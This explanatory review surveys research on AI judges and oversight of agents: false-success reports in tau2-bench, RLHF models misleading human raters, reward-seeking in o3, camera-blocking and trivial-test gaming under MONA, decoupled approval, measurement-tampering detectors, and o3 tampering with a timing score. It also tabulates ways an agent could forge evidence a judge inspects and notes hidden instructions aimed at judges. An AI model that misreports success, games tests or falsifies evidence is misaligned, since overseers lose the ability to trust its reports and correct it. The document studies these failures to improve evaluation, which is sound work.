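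A smaller test ran two live agents, built on the same model, on 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often, but GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points. The instructions could also have changed what the agents did, which is why the main experiment kept the actions fixed.

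GPT-5 labeled the true outcomes of 500 of the 800 runs, and its labels matched a human annotator's on all 50 tasks checked. The researchers chose web tasks because the agents could not alter the environment there. They warn that the results may not carry over to agents that edit files or run code, whose screenshots or logs could be false.

### Judges and classifiers reading the same conversations

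*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, its term for an agent reporting that it has finished when the underlying records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

Most of the runs came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program compares the final state with the required one, so the true outcome does not depend on what the agent says. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. Advani used the wording of the agent's last message to label 616 of these failures as false successes. A person who checked 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

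Advani had five language models judge a sample of about 300 runs under several sets of instructions. The judges were scored by *AUROC*, the probability that a judge is more suspicious of a randomly chosen false success than of a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. Simple classifiers based on counts of words and word pairs scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks outside their training data.

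In the main comparison, the classifiers used only the agent's closing message, while most of the judges' prompts included the whole conversation, with the results of the agent's database queries. Advani also gave three of the judges the official task specification, which lists the expected actions. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.63 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.53, but made no difference to Llama 3.3's. The judges' input contained useful signs of failure that another program could find, so the fault in these runs was in the judges rather than their input.

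However, the classifiers had an advantage because, unlike the judges, they learned from labelled examples. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, their scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. The classifiers had partly learned what failure looks like in one kind of business, which is different from checking whether a refund exists.

The labels and the classifiers both relied on the closing message, so a classifier might only rediscover the labelling rule. Advani retrained one on everything except that message. It scored 0.924 on randomly chosen runs, compared with 0.934 for a classifier using only the message, so the signal was also present outside the words that determined the labels.

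The paper also makes a more striking but less reliable comparison. Advani reports that if staff can review only the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But his precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs scored by the classifier were false successes, compared with about 45% of those scored by the judge. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, so it gives a fairer comparison.

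The judges were also swayed by confidence. Advani compared failed runs in which the agent claimed success with failed runs in which the agent admitted that it could not finish. The judges were consistently more suspicious of the agents that admitted failure.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to use personal apps such as email and payments. The judges and classifiers both read the list of calls that each agent made to the apps, but they answered different questions. The best judge scored 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95. This result does not show that the judges were bad at telling success from failure, because every run in this test had failed. The runs differed only in whether the agent reported success or failure, while the judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task. The right answer was always no, and a perfect judge that gave this answer with equal confidence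 each time would score 0.5.

### When someone else can check the result

False success made up 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and shop tasks, where only the agent could change the records. It made up 3% of the failures (15 of 442) in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. In 79% of the telecom failures, the agent acknowledged that it had not completed the task.

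A second party who can check for themselves changes the evidence rather than the judge's skill, so the result is encouraging for that kind of fix. Advani treats it only as a hypothesis. Only one group of tasks had such a second party. It had 15 cases of false success and differed from the other groups in many ways. The labelling may also have contributed, because many of the phrases that marked a false success concern refunds, bookings and orders, so the rule could have missed some false claims about phone repairs.

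### Changing the judge and the source separately

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) took away evidence instead of changing the agent's words. They used public collections of AI-written text whose errors were already known, and ran the same judge with the same instructions, once with the source material and once without it. They then repeated the comparison with other judges.

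In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give enough information, although one of them quoted a price range per square foot. The answer was cautious and well written, and nothing in it revealed the error. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the passages, the same judge noticed the price range.

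The clearest test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the documents, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587, only slightly better than chance. With the documents, they reached 0.775 to 0.795. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per unit of text as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing Gemini with Claude Opus raised balanced accuracy by 0.012 when neither had the document, while giving Gemini the document raised it by about 0.22.

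With the document, Gemini wrongly flagged 15% of the supported claims, down from 43%. Together with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that the share of unsupported claims it passed fell from about 42% to about 26%.

These results do not prove that a much better judge would also fail without the source. The relevant fact may be in a model's training data, and Kumar and colleagues describe the small differences between their three judges as a plateau over a narrow range. Still, using a stronger judge did little to make up for the missing document.

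Giving the judge the source text did not always help much. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge could not make use of so much text. In translations from English into German and Russian, the share of marked errors that judges found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when they also saw the original sentence. Extra genuine material could even mislead the judge. A judge of news summaries had a balanced accuracy of 0.769 with the article, but only 0.618 when it also received a correct summary written by a person. The judge had the evidence it needed but used it badly, because it seemed to treat anything missing from the human summary as an error.

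Missing evidence can also make responses worse when a system revises them to address the judge's complaints. In one experiment, models revised their responses to prompts with checkable requirements, such as a length or format. The original responses met 84% of the requirements. After revision based on complaints from a judge that had not seen the requirements, this fell to 70%. Telling the models to revise without giving them any complaints raised it from 84% to 87%.

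All three authors work at a company called Hosho. They wrote down 83 detailed predictions before running the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the thresholds they had set. Fifty results went in the predicted direction. Most numerical predictions from their theory failed, but the broad difference between judges with and without the source held up well. The authors disclose every shortfall, but they kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm when the predictions were written.

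### The wrong document

In one condition, the judge received a document of the right kind and length that belonged to a different question. This is closer to giving the judge false evidence, but it probably had the opposite effect to the one a tampering agent would want.

The judge had to find errors that people had marked in AI-written answers. Kumar and colleagues call a complaint about correct text a "false positive". "False alarm" is clearer here because it distinguishes this error from the opposite one, in which the judge passes failed work.

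| What the judge saw with the answer | Marked errors it found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another question's source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The correct source | 92% | 7.5 |

The authors had predicted that the wrong document would leave the share of errors found almost unchanged. Instead, the judge complained about much more of the text, and some of the extra complaints happened to be about real errors. An unrelated document makes even a correct answer look unsupported. But an agent that tampers with its evidence would supply a document that agrees with its false answer.

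The figures also depend on how complaints are matched to marked errors. In this table, a small language model was used to match them. With the same method on a larger sample from the same collection, the share of errors found rose from 65% without the correct source to 91% with it. With a stricter rule based on quoted text, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The 1,100 labelled claims do not have this problem, because the judge's answer could be compared directly with the human label.

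### Why missing evidence is different from false evidence

A blank record and a forged one can be equally uninformative, but they are likely to lead to different mistakes.

If the office manager receives no photographs, she knows something is missing. She can ask for them, refuse to give a mark, or rely on how often the floor is clean. If she receives last Tuesday's photograph of a clean floor, she has no obvious reason to ask for anything else. The forged photograph makes her more confident in the wrong answer than she would be with none.

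In the experiments that withheld the source, judges were often too suspicious. The judge of news summaries flagged 80% of the correct sentences as errors without the article and 31% with it. Forged evidence that supports bad work should instead lead judges to accept that work. The repairs also differ, because someone who notices that evidence is missing can supply it, while forged evidence has to be discovered first.

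Kumar and colleagues did present false material in one experiment, but to models answering questions rather than to judges. They gave each model a plausible wrong answer as if it were background knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered 33% of the questions correctly, compared with 45% with no background material and 95% with the genuine material. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 36%, 32% and 93%. False material was therefore worse than none only for the stronger model. A judge might react differently, since it can compare the material with the work it is judging.

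### An experiment that would test falsified evidence

To close this gap, researchers would need to vary both how good the judge is and how misleading the evidence is in the same experiment. They could start with pairs of runs on the same task, one successful and one failed, and establish each outcome with a check that neither the agent nor the judge can influence.

*FormalJudge* (2026) describes a benchmark that could be adapted for this. It is meant to detect agents that invent results when a tool fails instead of admitting the failure. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent must read a local file and produce a particular output, and the designers create two versions of the run.

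For each failed run, the researchers could give the judge one of five kinds of evidence:

- the genuine log
- no log
- the genuine log with a confident but misleading note
- a forged log that contains a detectable mistake, such as a date from before the run began
- the log from the matching successful run

The experiment would be repeated with cheap and expensive judges, with and without warnings, and with a simulated human judge. The judges also need to assess successful runs, because a judge that rejects everything would otherwise appear to catch every forgery.

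If the usual repairs work only on the judge, better judges should improve a lot against the misleading note, less against the flawed forgery, and not at all against the copied log. The last result follows from the proof about identical evidence, so the copied log would mainly test the set-up. If a judge did catch the copied log, something else must have revealed the failure, such as a file name or the length of the run.

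The flawed forgeries would provide the new information by showing how far real judges fall short of the best possible one. Researchers could then remove the mistakes from the forgeries one at a time and measure how quickly a better judge loses its advantage. Judges should also be allowed to answer that the evidence is insufficient. They would probably do so often when the log was missing, but the experiment would show whether they ever did so when it was forged.

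### Judges that gather their own evidence

An agentic judge, under the definition used by You and colleagues, must obtain evidence beyond what comes with the work, verify a particular point, or reconsider its judgment in light of another check. Asking the same model for a score several times and taking a vote does not qualify. The researchers examined 34 tool-using judges in detail and found that running code and searching for information were the most common methods.

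*AJ-Bench* (2026) compares judges that can use tools and inspect the environment with judges that only read what they are given. The judges with access had F1 scores 0.13 higher on average. They had more evidence and more opportunity to reason about it, so the figure does not isolate the value of the evidence.

The advantage is much less consistent on older benchmarks, in which the judge chooses the better of two written responses. You et al. compared five active judges with three reasoning models that used no tools. On RM-Bench, one active judge scored 83.7% and the best reasoning model scored 73.9%, but the other four active judges scored between 50% and 67%. On JudgeBench, the best score was 67.7% without tools and 66.7% with them. These benchmarks show the judge both responses, so there is often little decisive evidence left to find. Using tools to gather evidence should help most when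 the answer depends on something outside the text, such as whether a refund is in the database.

*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge for agents that operate phones and computers. After the agent finishes, the judge examines the state of the machine. If the task was to change a setting, for example, the judge can check the setting directly instead of relying on a screenshot of the settings page.

Other judges create new evidence by testing the agent. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge joins a simulated world as one of its characters. It sets up a situation, talks to the agent, and checks whether the agent's later actions match what the agent said. The judge can inspect the scene but cannot use its inspection tools to change the world or what the agent sees. Before each test, it decides what would count as a pass, a fail or insufficient evidence.

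Independent evidence can also show whether the agent or the scoring program was wrong. If an agent claims success but the recorded score is zero, the agent may have made a false claim or the scoring program may have failed good work. The method in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) grades the run again and compares the agent's claim with the new result. It marks any pass it cannot verify as unconfirmed.

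Some evaluations avoid the search by giving the judge the truth. In *DecepEval* (2026), the judge receives a description of the environment's true state along with the agent's final answer and any files it produced. The judge counts a false claim as deceptive only if the agent had received the correct information and the judge can rule out an ordinary error. Researchers can provide this description because they know the true state of the test environment, but outside a test, someone would have to establish it first.

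### When the agent can falsify what the judge finds

Gathering evidence protects the judge only if the agent could not tamper with the place where the judge looks. An agent that repairs software usually has permission to change files, and those may include the files that a judge would later open. The table gives some hypothetical examples:

| What the judge does | How an agent could falsify the result | What would make this harder |
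|---|---|---|
| Opens a file of results | It writes down results it never obtained | Recalculating them from the original data |
| Reruns the software tests | It changes the tests so that they always pass | Running the original tests on a clean machine |
| Inspects the machine after the run | It alters the logs or the program that displays them | Copying the disk and reading it on another machine |
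| Looks up a refund in a database | It marks the refund as paid without sending any money | Checking the bank's own record |
| Sets up a test situation | It recognises the test and behaves well only then | Making the test look like an ordinary request |

Waiting until the agent has stopped prevents it from reacting to the judge's questions, but doesn't undo changes it has already made. If the robot pushed the crumbs under a rug before switching itself off, the office manager could walk down to the kitchen afterward and still see a clean floor unless they lifted the rug.

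Letting a judge look for evidence also gives the agent new ways to manipulate it. A file might contain text telling the judge to pass the work. You et al. list such hidden instructions among the safety risks of judges with tools. They also warn that a judge may search for the wrong thing or misread what it finds, and then give a verdict that looks well supported because it comes with a long list of checks.

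Adding checks makes forgery harder when the checks draw on sources that the agent cannot control all at once. To fake a refund, an agent might have to alter the shop's database, the bank's record and the customer's statement so that all three agree. But if the judge reads all three through a program on the agent's machine, the agent only needs to alter that program.

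## Experiments that train agents or detectors

The experiments on language-model judges mostly used misleading text that researchers produced on purpose. Training can lead an agent to mislead a judge in similar ways without anyone asking it to. To find out when this happens, researchers train an agent against an imperfect judge and compare the judge's scores with a better measure of the agent's work.

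### Training models on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote code to solve a programming problem.

People are too slow to score every answer during training, so the researchers automated the scoring. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar answers and arguments, and the other on the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that people checking code wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on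 average.

People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could see the question, the passage, both options and the model's argument. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | False positive rate before training | False positive rate after training |
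|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that each model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed does not explain the rise in those rates.

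After training, the reading model was better at inventing evidence and at defending a wrong answer consistently. Before training, it sometimes switched from arguing for one option to arguing for the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which led evaluators to rely more on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not making less effort.

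The reading task is a case of evaluator manipulation. The passage was genuine, and readers with no time limit had worked out the correct answers from it, so a more careful judge could have avoided the error without new evidence. An invented statistic in the model's argument is false evidence of a sort, but the evaluator could check the passage for it. The programming task is less clear-cut. The program was genuine and complete, but most evaluators judged it by a few test results, which were also genuine but showed too little of its behavior.

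However, the training may have been faulty. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They report that the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

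If they are right, the human ratings still show that people accepted more of these models' wrong answers after the models were trained, but not that standard training usually has this effect. Better evidence about AI judges comes from the 2026 experiment in which a larger judge exposed agents trained against a smaller one.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to prioritize satisfying the grader, meaning whatever scores it, over doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from late in the training of an OpenAI model. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

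*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) is a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences cause its behaviour. Telling the model what the grader prefers is an unreliable test, because models may not believe claims in their prompts. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

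They trained two copies of each model. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards a coding style $f$ and a developer $D$ who prefers the opposite style. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use style $f$:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the developer prefers its opposite. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The conflict between grader and developer matters because without it, a model might adopt a style because it assumed the developer wanted it too, or because it had just read so much about it.

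Højmark and colleagues applied this to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, at several stages of its training that came before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, stayed comparatively small.

The effect extended to honesty. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion, while early in training this belief made little difference.

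To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit its reward. That version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap grew far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to exploit its reward less thoroughly.

Reward-seeking can motivate a model to do honest work, flatter the judge or falsify a log. Using an unfamiliar judge doesn't remove this motive, because the model needs only a belief about what that judge rewards. Reward-seeking also makes good test results harder to interpret, since a model may keep its promises only because it believes the test rewards honesty.

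### An agent that blocks the camera

*MONA* includes an experiment in which training produces input tampering. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The task is to push one box into the hole. A camera points at the hole from the other end of the hole's row, and the run stops when the camera detects a box falling in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step.

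The agent can earn more by pushing one box in front of the camera, pushing the second into the hole unseen, and then pushing in the first. Before step penalties, this earns 2 instead of 1. Under the reward the researchers intended, the first box is worth 1 and each further box −1, so the trick earns 0. Blocking the camera hides the evidence that should have ended the run, though the camera doesn't calculate the score.

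With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera. With MONA, it pushed a single box into the hole, as intended. MONA gives an action no credit for later rewards, so the reward for an extra box did not encourage the agent to block the camera. The agent's only training signal about long-term effects was an overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how useful each action is for the rest of the task.

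The researchers also varied how many steps of future reward counted in training. The more steps counted, the more often the agent learned to block the camera. When they changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, training could include more steps before the agent learned to block it. They also started one agent with the habit of always blocking the camera, and MONA trained it out of the habit, which shows that the method can remove the behavior as well as keep the agent from discovering it.

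The overseer in this experiment was a program with access to the boxes' true positions. It based its approval on how well an agent doing the task properly would perform from each position, and in some runs the researchers added random errors. The experiment therefore shows that MONA removes the incentive to prepare for future tampering, but it doesn't test an overseer that has to rely on the blocked camera's picture.

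### Tests written by the agent they test

The same paper has a more realistic example with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and had to run it against those tests. An AI judge checked that each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem.

The model given ordinary training learned to write trivial tests. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program passed all ten by returning the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set it had not written. The researchers had told both models to behave like bad programmers, because Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to show much improvement.

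In the sorting example, every test was correct and every result was genuine, so there was nothing false for the AI judge to find, but the results no longer indicated whether the program could sort. This counts as input tampering because the model had changed what a "pass" indicates about its work. In the two-swap test, the separate tests serve as genuine evidence and expose the error.

An agent trained with MONA will almost always get less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and it will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise as good. The researchers give the example of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which made a famous move that expert players first thought was a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for current systems.

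It also doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The kitchen robot might need only one step to send last Tuesday's photograph.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, also train agents on approval for each action, but they separate the action the agent takes from the action it asks about. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor's answer changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

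Suppose the kitchen robot can either mop, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the robot receives at that step. If the robot asks the supervisor to score the action it takes, it receives 1 for mopping and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

Now suppose the robot draws its question separately from its action and is equally likely to choose either action. It presses the button half the time whatever it asks, which adds 5 to both scores on average. Questions about mopping score 6 on average, compared with 5 for questions about the button. The robot learns to mop, although it could still press the button.

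The proof has the same structure. Let $s$ be the current state, $k$ the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's approval of it, and $c$ the amount that the action actually taken adds to the score. When the agent learns by *policy gradients*, a method that adjusts the probability of each action directly, its average adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

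The last factor is zero because the probabilities of the actions must add to 1. The added score therefore cancels out, as long as it doesn't depend on the question. Uesato and colleagues consider this condition too strong for many real settings. The condition fails if an action raises only the scores for questions about that action.

The experiments tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. The simulation stores each score as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push or throw these blocks. An agent counted as tampering if the score it received ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The table gives the results for one task, with two learning algorithms for the approval-trained agents.

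| How the agent learned | Runs with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
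| True rewards through a protected channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the protected channel disturbed the blocks in 6% of runs even though it had nothing to gain from moving them, so decoupled approval with policy gradients did as well as one could expect. Much of the improvement came from approval itself, without decoupling. Agents that asked about the action they took no longer sought out the blocks, but they tampered with any that lay on their way to the apples.

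The researchers built the detector from labelled examples. In tests on new examples, it caught every instance of tampering by an ordinary agent. The agent with the penalty, which trained against the detector, learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of runs. In October 2026, Google reported a related effect from a training run that had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, as the next section describes.

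### Can decoupled approval stop false evidence?

Decoupled approval protects the score on its way from the supervisor to the agent. In the kitchen example, it would deal with a robot that adds points to the manager's mark in the spreadsheet. Uesato and colleagues assume that the approval itself is accurate and model it as depending on the true state $s$. In their experiments, the supervisor was a program trained on the true rewards.

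The following argument extends their model to a supervisor who sees only evidence. The approval becomes $\delta(O(s), k)$, where $O(s)$ is what the evidence shows. The same proof still removes the added score $c$, but the agent now learns to choose whatever looks best given the evidence. Suppose the kitchen camera is showing an old picture of a clean floor. If the robot asks whether it should mop or switch itself off, the manager will prefer that it switch off. Separating the question from the action doesn't prevent this, because the manager still sees the old picture.

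Decoupling weakens the incentive to put up the old picture. The robot gets no credit for how the picture affects later answers, because each answer counts only towards the action it concerns. It will learn to put up the picture only if the manager approves when it asks. She would refuse if the proposal were plain, but she might approve a complicated command whose effect on the camera she did not understand. People face the same problem with the plans for the vault.

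*MONA* tested a related way of approving each action. A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from its summaries. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would earn a higher score. They based approval of each summary on how well a fixed copy of the model made the decision from it. The model being trained learned to reveal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy responded to that tone.

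The researchers therefore recommend that the overseer approve an action because it looks like a good idea, without observing its results. This also limits what an agent can gain by falsifying evidence of the results, but it requires the overseer to predict whether the action will work.

### A benchmark for tampering with measurements

The remaining approach is to detect false evidence after the agent has produced it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for testing this, one of them based on the diamond in the vault. Each example contains a text, several yes-or-no measurements and the actual outcome. A good outcome almost always makes every measurement positive, but tampering can make them all positive even when the outcome is bad.

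In the *trusted set* of examples, the measurements always match the outcome. This set represents simple cases where people understand what the AI did and can rule out tampering. The *untrusted set* is wider and harder, and the detector gets no labels showing which measurements are wrong. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if its outcome is good and a *fake positive* if its outcome is bad.

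| Collection | What the model reads | Measurements | True outcome | Fake positives in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Code in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its description includes "Diamond" | Whether the diamond is still there | 8% |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI's plan to reach a profit target | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines transactions | Whether the money is really in the account | 13% |
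| Text properties | A text and a list of conditions, each with changes to make if it holds | Whether the changed text contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | Whether the last condition holds | 2% |
| Function correctness | A program, its task and 5 to 10 tests | The result of each test | Whether the program is correct | About 5% |

In one fake positive from the vault collection, the protector rewrites the code that reports the vault's shine and description, and the robber then swaps the diamond for a rock that is just as hard. All three measurements are therefore positive.

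The other collections are less like a falsified sensor. GPT-4 supplied the stories, the auditor's findings, and the true outcomes, since nobody carries out the plans. In the text collection, other conditions can trigger similar changes and make it look as if the last condition held. The programs in the last collection are wrong but pass every listed test, so their evidence is genuine but incomplete.

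### The detectors and how they did

Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements. They then turned the models into detectors in several ways, often by adding a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations.

- Two simple baselines trained the whole model to predict whether every measurement would be positive. One used only the trusted set, and the other used both sets.
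- A third method trained only a new probe on the trusted set, on top of a model that could already predict measurements in both sets.
- The tampering probe learned to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests that someone tampered with some of the measurements but not all of them.
- The "dirtiness" probe learned to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake ones would look stranger than real ones.
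- Another method erased the information in the model's calculations that most directly showed whether all the measurements were positive. It then trained a probe on the trusted set, hoping that the probe would find the true outcome instead.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* left some untrusted examples out when training the model's overall prediction, so that the prediction would depend on the outcome and not on signs of tampering.

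The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC for separating real positives from fake ones. They trained another probe on the true outcomes, which the detectors never saw, and used its score as a ceiling.

On the vault collection, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that these methods nearly matched the ceiling, but in another that none came close. On the stories, the tampering probe did best but fell well short of a nearly perfect ceiling. Probes trained on the trusted set scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake positives above real ones.

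The tampering probe also clearly beat the baselines on the text collection, but stayed well below the ceiling. On the programs, no method improved much on the baselines. The models had trouble even predicting the measurements there, with an AUROC of 0.77 for a single measurement, compared with 0.97 for the vault.

### Using what the model knows

Real and fake positives have identical measurements, so no judge who sees only the measurements can do better than an AUROC of 0.5.

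The detectors can also use the text describing what happened and the model's internal calculations. The probes try to extract the model's knowledge about the missing diamond, which makes the benchmark a practical test of eliciting latent knowledge. A good programmer could find the theft by reading the code, but the untrusted examples stand in for cases that people cannot understand, so the true outcomes of those examples are withheld during training.

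Roger and colleagues argue that finding tampering may be easier than eliciting other kinds of knowledge, partly because failed attempts can leave evidence. If the kitchen robot replaces one camera's picture but not another's, the pictures disagree. A detector might learn from such failures what a successful attempt looks like, and the tampering probe relies on this.

The other reason is that agreement between measurements can have different causes. Two cameras normally both show a clean floor because the floor is clean, but after successful tampering they do so because the robot altered both pictures. A model that predicts the pictures accurately might represent these causes differently, even though the pictures are the same. Exclusion fine-tuning is meant to use this difference.

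These are hopes rather than guarantees. The text and program collections contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence, which may partly explain the weaker results. The vault collection makes the test somewhat easier because its final evaluation leaves out cases where the diamond is safe but someone has rigged a measurement.

Another limitation is that the researchers designed the false measurements themselves, and no agent was trying to evade the detectors. Wen and colleagues found that a probe could work on deliberately planted behaviour and fail elsewhere. Their version of an existing probe easily recognised bad code from a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave on a signal, but it did little better than guessing on code from their own model. The doubts about how they trained that model apply here too.

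All of these detectors also depend on a clean trusted set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures this dependence for a related problem, finding images that activate a hidden trigger in an image classifier. The AUROC of the best of its three methods fell from 0.997 with a clean reference set to 0.878 when 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

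If the same holds for measurements, the most damaging mistake would be to include in the trusted data a few undetected cases of the tampering the detector is supposed to find. The kitchen robot's developers would need to collect their trusted photographs on nights when someone had looked at the floor in person.

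## What has been recorded in real tests and training runs

Outside designed experiments, testers and developers have found misleading evidence in ordinary evaluations and training runs, where nobody had planned it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described several such cases in late 2025. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions didn't forbid it and whether or not the model understood that it was unwelcome. Testers care whether the score measures the intended ability. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that respects the intent of the instructions can score lower than one that ignores it.

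This definition covers more than evaluator manipulation and input tampering. In one of NIST's examples, the testing company Scale AI caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. The copied answers could still be correct. If so, a new judge would accept them too, and there would be no false evidence to replace. The score would be wrong only as a measure of whether the model could have solved the problems on its own, and the judge would need a record of the model's searches to assess that. Testers therefore have to decide what a score should measure before they can use the two-swap test.

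### A program that only appeared to be fast

METR, a research nonprofit, assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. In 2025 it spent 15 days testing early versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) published a system card describing how it tested these models and what it found.

In one of METR's tasks, the agent had to make an operation on a graphics processor run faster. According to OpenAI's summary, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. In some of these, the timer recorded a minimal runtime, so the program received an implausibly high score.

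The recorded runtime is the evidence, and the judge is the rule that turns a runtime into a score. Another rule that rewards speed would also give the false runtime a high score, but an accurate measurement would correct the error. This is therefore input tampering under the two-swap test.

OpenAI describes this case as tampering with the "scoring function", which both timed the program and scored it. If testers replaced that whole function, they would also replace the timer, and the error would disappear as if the scoring rule had been at fault. To tell which part was at fault, they have to replace the timer and the scoring rule separately.

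A better judge could have caught this particular forgery. Suppose the original program takes 10 milliseconds, and no program on that processor could take less than 4. A judge who knows that minimum will reject a recorded time of 0.01 milliseconds, although she still won't know how fast the program is. But knowing the minimum would not help her detect a false record of 7 milliseconds.

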